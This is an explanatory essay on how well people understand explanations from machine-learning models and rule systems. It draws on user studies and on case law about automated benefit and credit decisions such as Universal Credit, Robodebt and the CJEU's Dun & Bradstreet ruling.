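To find out what makes rules hard to use, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how long people took to answer questions about them. The rules were decision sets that recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each question gave three facts about an alien. Participants had to do one of three things:

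- predict a recommendation from the rules
- check whether a given recommendation fitted the rules
- decide whether changing one fact would change whether the recommendation was right

The researchers varied the number of lines, the length of each line, the number of times a term appeared, and the number of new concepts. A new concept was a combination of conditions that recurred in the rules. Some versions gave it a name and a separate definition, and others wrote out the conditions each time. The table shows the average extra time for a correct answer.

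| Change to the rules | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more item in each line's conclusion | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more appearance of each term | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Defining new concepts separately instead of spelling them out | 13.0 seconds | 7.9 seconds |

New concepts slowed people the most. Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added about nine. The effect of repeating terms was too small to distinguish from chance. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the work, also found the largest delays with new concepts.

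Separate definitions slowed readers down, which surprised the researchers, who had expected names to save time. This matters for the lender's rule trace, which first establishes that "the debt burden is high" and "employment is short" and then uses both terms to refuse the loan. The applicant might read a single longer line faster, such as "the lender refuses anyone whose debts take more than 40 per cent of income and who has been in the job for under two years". The result is also some evidence against Hewitt and colleagues' proposal to invent new words for a model's concepts, although the participants had little chance to learn a definition and reuse it.

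None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules led to slower answers instead of wrong ones. The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiments on length, questions about a changed fact took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer than predictions, and the odds of a correct answer were only about a fifth to a quarter as high. That would lower a group's score from 90 per cent correct to between 62 and 69 per cent. The loan applicant has to answer a similar question if she tries to work out from the rules what would have got her the loan, so it would be kinder to run the rules again and tell her.

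These figures probably overstate how well people can use the rules. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online but analysed the answers of only 367, mostly because the others had failed the practice questions. The researchers suspect that many of these people were rushing to get paid, but some may have been unable to use the rules.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people who can predict a model's output also notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online in the United States estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model, a weighted sum of features.

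Everybody saw the same eight facts about each flat. Some people had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one that used all eight. Half of each group could see the numbers inside the model, and for the rest it was a black box. The researchers chose flats for which the two models gave the same rounded price, so in the main comparisons only the presentation differed. In the first two experiments, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

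People who saw inside the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. Those who saw inside the eight-feature model were worst, behind even the people who saw no numbers. The researchers had not planned this second comparison, but the result was the same in both experiments.

Understanding the simple model did not lead people to make better use of it. On ordinary flats, those who could see inside it followed its predictions no more closely than those with the eight-feature black box, although everyone would have done better on average by simply copying the model. The third experiment checked this with a measure called *weight of advice*:

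weight = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and changes the estimate to $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The two groups again did not differ significantly. It also didn't matter whether the researchers described the black box as a model or as a human expert.

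The most worrying result is that, in the first two experiments, people who could see inside the models corrected an excessive price less than people who could not. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms the flat had, so they priced an invented one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same flat with one bathroom.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the model's numbers distracted people from noticing that a flat was unusual. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw a model, and seeing its numbers no longer put them at a disadvantage. The fourth experiment tested the idea directly. Without a warning, people who saw the numbers again corrected the model less than those who didn't. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, they corrected it about as well as the others.

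The experiments used ordinary people, one kind of model and one task, so they do not show that an experienced loan officer would be distracted in the same way. They also give a good reason to use open models. The researchers designed the misleading flat after seeing from the model's numbers that it gave too much weight to bathrooms. An auditor with time to look for weaknesses can do the same, while someone estimating a price has other things to attend to.

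More detail can also make people rely on a system too much. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues in which overly detailed explanations from a medical advice system increased trust but led to over-reliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented over-reliance but reduced trust.

### Reading in facts that are not there

Even a faithful explanation can leave readers with false beliefs about the model. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants received explanations of models that predict a person's risk of chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body-mass index. The model was a decision tree for about half the participants and a logistic regression for the rest. A logistic regression adds up weighted features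 and converts the total into a probability.

Each participant saw four explanations and judged two statements about each as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One statement was about something the explanation contained, and the other was about something it left out, so the correct answer to the second was "cannot infer". For example, one explanation was a bar chart of how important each feature is to the model overall. It shows that glucose matters most, but not whether higher glucose raises or lowers the predicted risk.

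| Explanation | Correct about what it contained |
|---|---|
| A chart of how two features affect one person's result | 85% |
| A bar chart of each feature's overall importance | 68% |
| A change that would reverse one person's result | 53% |
| The whole model | 50% |

Guessing among three answers would give 33 per cent. People shown the whole model, which contains everything about how it decides, scored lowest. On the statements about missing information, people did best with the contrastive explanation, but only 39 per cent of them answered correctly. Those who wrongly inferred something from the bar chart or the whole model were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't infer it.

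Xuan and colleagues conclude that the easier an explanation is to understand, the more it misleads. Their data only partly support this. The two charts were the easiest to understand, and people did read more into them than into the contrastive explanation. But the whole model was the hardest to understand, and people were not significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the charts. Each explanation also had its own pair of statements, some of which may have been harder than others. A safer conclusion is that understanding what an explanation contains does little to stop people from reading too much into it, since those who scored well on the first kind of statement did no better on the second.

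Participants were more likely to misread explanations of the decision tree than those of the logistic regression. They tended to assume that the feature in the tree's first question was the most important, but it isn't always, and the first question can even be redundant for a particular case, as it was for the tic-tac-toe board. The difference between the models only just reached statistical significance, and it may be partly due to the number of features, since the tree used three and the regression used seven.

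Here too, people's opinions were a poor guide to which explanations misled them. They rated the two charts as the easiest to understand, and they did understand what the charts showed, but they also drew false inferences from them. They were least satisfied with the amount of detail in the contrastive explanation, even though it misled them least. A lender that chose its letters by customer satisfaction might therefore drop the type that caused the fewest misunderstandings.

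### Following a language model's reasoning

A chain of thought gives readers much more opportunity to make their own connections. The tests with planted hints checked whether such a text mentioned a known influence on the answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) instead tested readers, asking them to identify which step in a reasoning text had influenced a later one. The correct answers came from counterfactual measurements, which test whether changing an earlier step would change a later one.

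Readers chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Pooling their answers helped only a little. On questions where readers largely agreed, the majority was right 42 per cent of the time. Agreement among readers is therefore weak evidence that they have understood how the model reached its answer, since many people can read the same wrong explanation into a text.

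A chain of thought may still help someone find a wrong sum or a dangerous plan, even if they don't know how the steps influenced each other. METR has this kind of use in mind. But a person who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer needs the connections that readers in the experiment failed to identify.

### Explanations that helped

People sometimes learn from explanations, especially when they have a specific task to use them for. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) describes a 2016 experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers to help repair a program that sorts messages by topic. Its training data contained many accidental clues. For instance, some authors used certain punctuation marks more than others did, so a program could learn to recognise a topic by the punctuation of the people who regularly wrote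 about it.

The workers looked at ten LIME explanations, each scoring the importance of words to one prediction, and marked the words that should not have mattered. The researchers removed those words from the training data and retrained the program. They repeated this three times, and the program did better on new kinds of text after every round.

This is stronger evidence than a favourable rating, because the explanations led to a measurable improvement in the model. The task suited the workers, since anyone can see that a comma is unrelated to a message's topic. They could not have spotted the cue to a patient's race in an X-ray so easily. Of the 15 studies of this kind that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni review, most are about text classification, and four used simulated feedback instead of real people.

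Some experiments have also found ways to improve people's understanding. Xuan and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and colleagues in which people understood a program for university admissions better when they could see inside it or try out different inputs, though those who saw inside it did not feel that they understood it better. They also cite a study by Lim and colleagues in which answers to "why" questions gave users the best understanding of a decision tree, ahead of answers to "why not", "how to" and "what if". These results are compatible with the flat-price experiments, in which seeing inside a simple model helped people predict its outputs but not correct its mistakes.

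### When developers write for patients and nurses

In these experiments, researchers chose the explanations and usually tested them beforehand. Most real explanations come from developers without a researcher's training. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) asked 194 graduate students to write explanations for a device that screens eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Many of the students had worked or interned as data scientists or software engineers. They received a trained network and a policy that required clear and accessible explanations, and the assignment involved about eight hours of work. Most wrote a handbook for the nurses who would operate the device and a handout for patients.

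Nearly all the explanations of individual results contained an eye photograph with highlighted areas, which students could produce with a ready-made program. Almost half did not say what the highlighted areas meant. Handbooks often used technical terms such as "confusion matrix", a table of a model's correct and incorrect answers. One student printed the attribution scores for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers, which no patient could use even though it may be faithful to the network.

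Nahar and colleagues judged 88 per cent of the students' solutions likely to be inscrutable to users without expertise in machine learning. They had interviewed patients and clinicians while preparing the study, but they did not test the students' explanations on either group. Two raters agreed closely on a sample of 40 explanations, which shows that they applied the criteria consistently but does not show that patients would have been confused. The students' course had concentrated on technical tools, which may have encouraged them to use those tools in the study.

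A more detailed policy made little difference. In a second experiment, with 70 of the students, the researchers made compliance part of the grade. More students then included items such as the device's limitations, and more considered how nurses would use it, but the language hardly improved. Across both experiments, only four patient handouts passed an automatic test for text that a 13- or 14-year-old could read. Students often claimed to have complied when they had not, although many admitted they did not know how to write plainly enough. One objected that "perfect English and documentation skills aren't typically required of software experts".

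A few students did write handouts that the researchers considered suitable for patients. In one, the student told the patient that the scan showed a serious form of the disease, described the abnormal blood vessels it involves and urged the patient to see an eye specialist quickly. The clinicians Nahar and colleagues had interviewed preferred even shorter handouts, with the result, the next step and someone to contact. Such a handout may well be what a patient needs most, but it is easy to understand largely because it leaves out how the network reached its result. A patient who doubted the diagnosis would know whom to call, but the handout would give them no basis for arguing that the network was wrong.

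## Rule-based decisions in public use: logs, notices and court rulings

A person needs to know how a system reached a decision to argue that it is wrong. A public office that decides by written rules can record every step, but the people affected rarely see the record and might struggle to use it if they did.

### What an audit log holds

An audit log is the stored form of a rule trace. Each line typically holds one rule's identifier and version, the values the rule used, the result and the time.

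The log needs to record the rule version because rules change. Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes, used to fall by 63 pence for every pound a claimant earned above a certain amount. The rate is now 55 pence. For someone earning £800 above that amount, the reduction is £504 at the old rate and £440 at the new one, so anyone who checks an old award against the current rules will get the wrong answer. The log also needs the time of the decision because data may be corrected afterwards. If an employer corrects a pay report a week later, the log shows which figure the engine used.

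Developers can use the logged details to replay a case and find the line where a calculation went wrong. Auditors can search millions of lines for a pattern, such as two salaries in one month and none in the next. A court can establish which rules an agency applied on a given day, and to which facts. All of them have time, expert help and a precise question, whereas a benefit claimant may know only that this month's payment is lower than last month's, and may have only a few weeks to object.

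### Four correct lines

Universal Credit starts from a maximum award, which depends on things like rent and children, and reduces it as pay rises. Some claimants can earn a fixed sum, the *work allowance*, before the reduction starts. Each calculation covers an *assessment period*, a month that always begins on the same date. Until November 2020, the software counted pay in the period when the employer reported paying it.

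Suppose a claimant has a maximum award of £1,500, a work allowance of £400 and monthly pay of £1,200. The engine deducts £440, which is 55 per cent of the £800 she earns above the allowance, and awards her £1,060.

Her assessment periods run from the 30th of one month to the 29th of the next, and her payday is the last day of the month. She gets April's pay on the 30th. But 31 May is a Sunday, so her employer pays her on Friday 29 May, and both paydays fall in the same period. The log reads:

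| Time | Rule and version | Values used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May, 02:14:07 | EARN-01 v3.2: add up pay in the period | £1,200 (30 April), £1,200 (29 May) | Pay: £2,400 |
| 30 May, 02:14:07 | EARN-04 v5.0: subtract the work allowance | £2,400, £400 | Pay that counts: £2,000 |
| 30 May, 02:14:08 | TAPER-02 v2.1: take 55 per cent | £2,000, 0.55 | Reduction: £1,100 |
| 30 May, 02:14:08 | AWARD-09 v4.3: subtract from the maximum | £1,500, £1,100 | Award: £400 |

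A month later the engine finds no pay in the period, makes no reduction and awards her £1,500.

Every line of the log is correct, and together the lines show accurately how the engine calculated £400. But the claimant wants to know why her money fell from £1,060, and no line mentions the previous month. The log gives the date 29 May but not the reason for it, that the 31st was a Sunday, because the calculation did not require that fact. She might conclude from "Pay: £2,400" that her employer had reported her pay wrongly.

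She also gets £220 less over the two months, £1,900 instead of £2,120. The engine subtracts only one work allowance from two months' pay, and in the next period she has no pay to subtract another from. The £220 is 55 per cent of one allowance. This loss is even harder to see because no rule calculates it, so it appears in neither month's log.

A notice that answered her question could read:

> Your payment for 30 April to 29 May is £400. Last month it was £1,060. Your monthly pay has not changed, but your payday, 31 May, was a Sunday, so your employer paid you on Friday 29 May. We count pay in the period when you receive it, under regulation 54 of the Universal Credit Regulations 2013, so we counted two months' pay in this period. If your employer had paid you on 31 May, you would have got £1,060. Next month we expect to count no pay and to give you £1,500. Over the two months you will get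 £220 less than usual, because we cannot carry your work allowance over. If you think this decision is wrong, you can ask us within one month to look at it again.

To write this notice, a program would compare the new log with the previous one, find the value that changed, and run the rules again with the second payment on 31 May. It would also need a calendar and the claimant's usual payday. The notice leaves out most of the calculation, but it is faithful because a developer can check each figure against the log or the extra run. It also makes it obvious that the result is odd, which the log does not.

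### The mothers who were paid twice

This problem affected many claimants, possibly 85,000. The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) concerned four working mothers with paydays at or near the end of their assessment periods. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, got about £750 of Universal Credit for a period with one salary payment, about £480 for a period with two and over £900 for a period with none. Claire Woods, who worked for a county council, once got £64.91. The women described rent arrears, overdrafts and visits to food banks. Woods turned down a promotion and later took less skilled work with employers who paid on safer dates.

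The women also lost work allowances. In 2018, someone with a payday on the last day of the month could lose four of them. The allowance was then £192 for these women, and losing it reduced their payment by 63 per cent of that, or about £121, so four lost allowances came to about £484 over the year. Johnson told the court that she was losing about £500. She could not understand why she received "so much less money than someone else in exactly the same position" who had applied on a different day. Like the claimant in the example, she was asking for a contrastive explanation, though she was comparing herself with another person. She received less because she had applied on 31 August, so her assessment period began on the last day of the month. Nobody at the Jobcentre had warned her that the date mattered.

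The computer had applied the regulations correctly. A lower court had thought otherwise, because regulation 54 requires only that the calculation be "based on" the pay received in a period, which seemed to leave room for adjustments. Lady Justice Rose held in the leading judgment on appeal that the wording was meant to let a computer work out millions of awards without an official having to judge which month each payment belonged to. An auditor who compared the women's logs with the regulations would therefore have found no mistake.

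The women still won, because the court ruled that the minister's refusal to make an exception for them was irrational and therefore unlawful. Counting pay by date was well justified in general, but the department's own barrister accepted that its effect on these women was arbitrary and served no policy. Rose found nothing in the internal papers to show that anyone had pointed out the problem to the minister when the rules were designed. Since nobody had ever had a reason for this result, a rule trace could not have contained one.

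The department argued that a change would be too expensive. One official put the minimum cost of rebuilding the calculator at about £7.35 million and said that correcting a single case by hand would take an hour and a half. Rose replied that weekends and bank holidays are predictable, so a program could recognise a payday that coincides with the end of a period and move the second salary to the next period.

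Part of the cause also lay outside the benefit computer, in the dates employers reported. In its guidance, the tax authority told employers who paid early because of a weekend to report the usual payday rather than the actual payment date. If employers had done so, people whose contracts named the last day of the month would not have had the problem, though those paid on the last working day still might have. A log could show which date an employer reported, but not that the employer should have reported a different one.

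### A repair that depends on the explanation

New regulations took effect on 16 November 2020. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) gives their purpose as counting only one set of earnings per assessment period for people with monthly pay. If an employer reports two monthly salaries in one period, the department may assign one to another period. For the claimant in the example, this would restore an award of £1,060 in both months.

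The word "may" matters, and so does how the department chose to use the power. Osborne reports in *UC and 'double payment' of wages* that the department planned to correct cases by hand instead of changing the automatic calculation. It expected claimants to notice the problem in their award notification and get in touch before the payment arrived. A claimant therefore had to understand the calculation to benefit from the correction, and a notification that listed only correct sums would not have shown her that anything was wrong.

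The new rules did not settle awards already made. In a later appeal to the Upper Tribunal, *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, the judge considered the effect of the *Johnson* ruling and set aside as unlawful four decisions about one claimant, dated between February and November 2020. The department had to decide them again.

### What claimants receive

The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a British charity, has studied what the department tells claimants. Its report *You reap what you code* (Mears and Howes, 2023) draws on about 2,500 problem cases and interviews with 13 advisers and 28 claimants. The cases show what can go wrong but not how often, because people rarely report a payment they understand.

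The study also found advantages in the online system. Advisers said they could look up a claimant's statements and messages immediately, whereas with older benefits they would have had to make a formal request for records. The department had also improved its monthly payment statements, which now explained, for example, why help with housing might be less than the rent.

Even with a perfect log, the claimant's statement would still leave out the parts of the award that the system has decided do not apply, because it lists only the parts the claimant gets. One mother did not know that she could claim an extra amount for her disabled son, although he had been receiving a disability benefit for over a year and a half. Nothing on her statement was false, but it had no line about the extra amount for her to question.

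Letters about Universal Credit overpayments were vaguer still. In the study's mock-up of one, the department had paid a claimant £3,255.20 and should have paid £1,798.14, because of changes to "Housing; Children; Take-home pay; Other benefits; and Advances". The letter gives no figure for any of these. Staff could open a page that showed each part of the award before and after the recalculation, month by month. A claimant could probably have followed this breakdown, but the letters left it out. For housing benefit, an older scheme, regulations require councils to explain in the notice how they calculated the overpayment.

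When the department revised an award for an earlier month, the new statement replaced the old one. The only visible sign of the change was a different date in a section about appeals, which claimants had to click to open. In one case, officials insisted that a carer had received a certain payment because it appeared on their screen, which showed the revised award. The carer had to find bank statements to prove what had arrived. An audit log is meant to prevent this by adding a line for each correction and keeping the old ones. The department said in 2022 that showing both versions would require complex technical work, and CPAG's *Digitalisation and rights in universal credit* (2024) still lists overwritten statements among the problems.

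The Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Universal credit claimants left in the dark about their entitlements*, which summarises an earlier CPAG report, says that helpline staff often could not explain an award because they had no access to the calculation. A claimant in the 2023 study said that an official told her she was not allowed to know how the department had calculated the figure.

### Hours of care by formula

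In 2016 the US state of Arkansas began using a formula to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get. Until then, nurses had used their own judgement. Under the new method, a nurse asked more than 200 questions, and a program used about 60 of the answers to place the person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. One woman with cerebral palsy had her hours cut from 56 a week to 32, though her condition had not improved.

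A log for such a case would record only that the person's answers put them in a certain group and that this group gets 32 hours. It would not show why the group gets 32 hours, or why a small difference between two people's answers could put them in groups with very different amounts of help. The nurses could not explain this either, because they only entered the answers.

In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped the state from using the formula on the people who had sued, because the state had not properly informed and consulted the public before changing the rules. The dispute also revealed programming mistakes. The software handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which affected the hours of hundreds of people, and one version did not account for diabetes-related problems. A trace would have repeated such a mistake in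 every case, so someone had to compare the program with the method it was supposed to carry out to find it.

### A perfect trace of an unlawful rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a calculation can be correct at every step even if the state has no right to make it. From 2016 the government compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the tax office's record of their annual income. If the two did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. It then used this average to calculate how much benefit the person should have received, and the government demanded the rest back.

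Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses his job and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the other half. Suppose also that benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. He correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. A log of the later check would read, for each of them:

1. Annual income from the tax office: A$26,000.
2. Average income per fortnight: 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000.
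3. Reduction in benefit: (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450.
4. Benefit due: 500 − 450 = A$50.
5. Benefit paid: A$500. Debt: A$450.

Over 13 fortnights, the debt comes to A$5,850. The tax figure and the arithmetic are correct, but he owes nothing, because his benefit legally depended on his income in each fortnight, which was zero. An annual average could not show that fortnightly income. In November 2019, Australia's Federal Court declared in *Amato v Commonwealth*, with the government's agreement, that one such debt had no valid basis. By then, the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

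The justification missing from MYCIN's traces could usually be found in a textbook or an expert's memory, but Robodebt's averaging rule had none. A clearer letter, with the five steps in plain English, would have helped people see what the government had assumed, but it would not have made the debt valid.

### What the EU's highest court requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025.

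An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which rates people's ability to pay. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, but Dun & Bradstreet objected that this would reveal a trade secret. It had told CK that it weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal. An Austrian court thought this strongly suggested that Dun & Bradstreet's information was false.

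That court asked an expert what information CK needed. He listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula gave to each of her facts, and the ranges within which different facts received the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of scores that the same formula had produced over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU, by contrast, held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. The explanation must therefore be both faithful and comprehensible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court reasoned that people can't effectively contest an automated decision or give their own view of it, as they are entitled to do, unless they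 understand the reasons for it. The company must provide an explanation even if the system is complex.

The court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a contrastive explanation. The Universal Credit claimant's notice includes one in the sentence about a payment on 31 May.

Telling people which changes to their data would have altered a decision is sensible, because it gives them something they can use and doesn't require them to follow a formula. CK, who was refused a €10 phone contract, had her date of birth, address and sex on file. If she learned that a different address would have got her the contract, she would have grounds to complain of unfair treatment, but she still wouldn't know why the address counted, and few people would move house to get such a contract. A company could also report only the least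 embarrassing of the possible changes.

CK also couldn't tell whether such a statement was true, and she had good reason to doubt what the company told her. The judgment addresses this partly by requiring a company that claims the information contains trade secrets or other people's data to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law can't exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, as Austria's did. The formula may therefore be essential to the official who checks CK's explanation, even if it wouldn't help her understand the decision.

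### Which systems the laws cover

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions have applied since May 2018 and cover any technology. Article 22 covers decisions that a system makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects, so it applies to a program that refuses loans under five handwritten rules as well as to a neural network. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, a credit score can also qualify when another company makes the final decision but "draws strongly" on the score. The UK has had its own version of the GDPR since it left the EU, and its courts do not have to follow the 2025 judgment.

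Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. A person can ask whoever used a high-risk AI system what part it played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. High-risk systems include many that assess people's credit or entitlement to public benefits. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions a person makes with the help of an AI system. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

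Most handwritten rules fall outside the AI Act. Its introductory text excludes systems that only carry out operations automatically under rules defined solely by people, so a benefit calculator like the one in the example is probably not covered. The line is not completely clear, though. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of AI because they draw conclusions from encoded knowledge, so MYCIN might be covered.

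Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it depends on the high-risk category, so it is uncertain how much people can use it before the later dates.

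### The case for publishing logs and code

Logs can still help the people they concern, because someone else can use them on their behalf. Mears and Howes describe an adviser whose client received £401 less in back payments than the adviser had calculated. She sent the department her own figures and asked how it had arrived at the total. After more than a month and a reminder, officials replied that the system had failed to recognise a correction to the client's housing costs and had taken the money off again. The client would probably never have known about the mistake without an adviser. If the adviser had had the log, she could have compared the two calculations line by line and found the mistake in an afternoon.

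Publishing the code would also let outsiders test cases that have not happened yet. CPAG's scorecard for *You Reap What You Code* (2023) recommends that the department publish the source code of Universal Credit. With that code, a programmer could have tried every combination of payday and assessment period and found the double salaries before any claimant lost money. In Arkansas, an expert could have compared the program with the published method before the program cut anyone's hours. A lawyer who read Robodebt's code would have seen the division by 26 and could have asked which law allowed it.

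Agencies can reasonably keep some logs and rules private. Individual logs contain personal data, so they should go only to the person concerned, her adviser and the bodies that hear her appeal. Publishing the rules that select cases for fraud checks might help people evade the checks. This argument is much weaker for the rules that calculate an award, because they are supposed to implement regulations that anyone can read.

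An agency's code can differ from the regulations, and only the regulations are law. If the agency publishes just the regulations, a claimant who appeals can show what the computer should have done but not what it did. Sir Stephen Sedley, a former appeal judge, made a similar point in his foreword to CPAG's *Computer says 'no!' Stage one* (2019). He wrote that the rule of law must at least mean that people can identify and correct errors in how the government computes their benefits.
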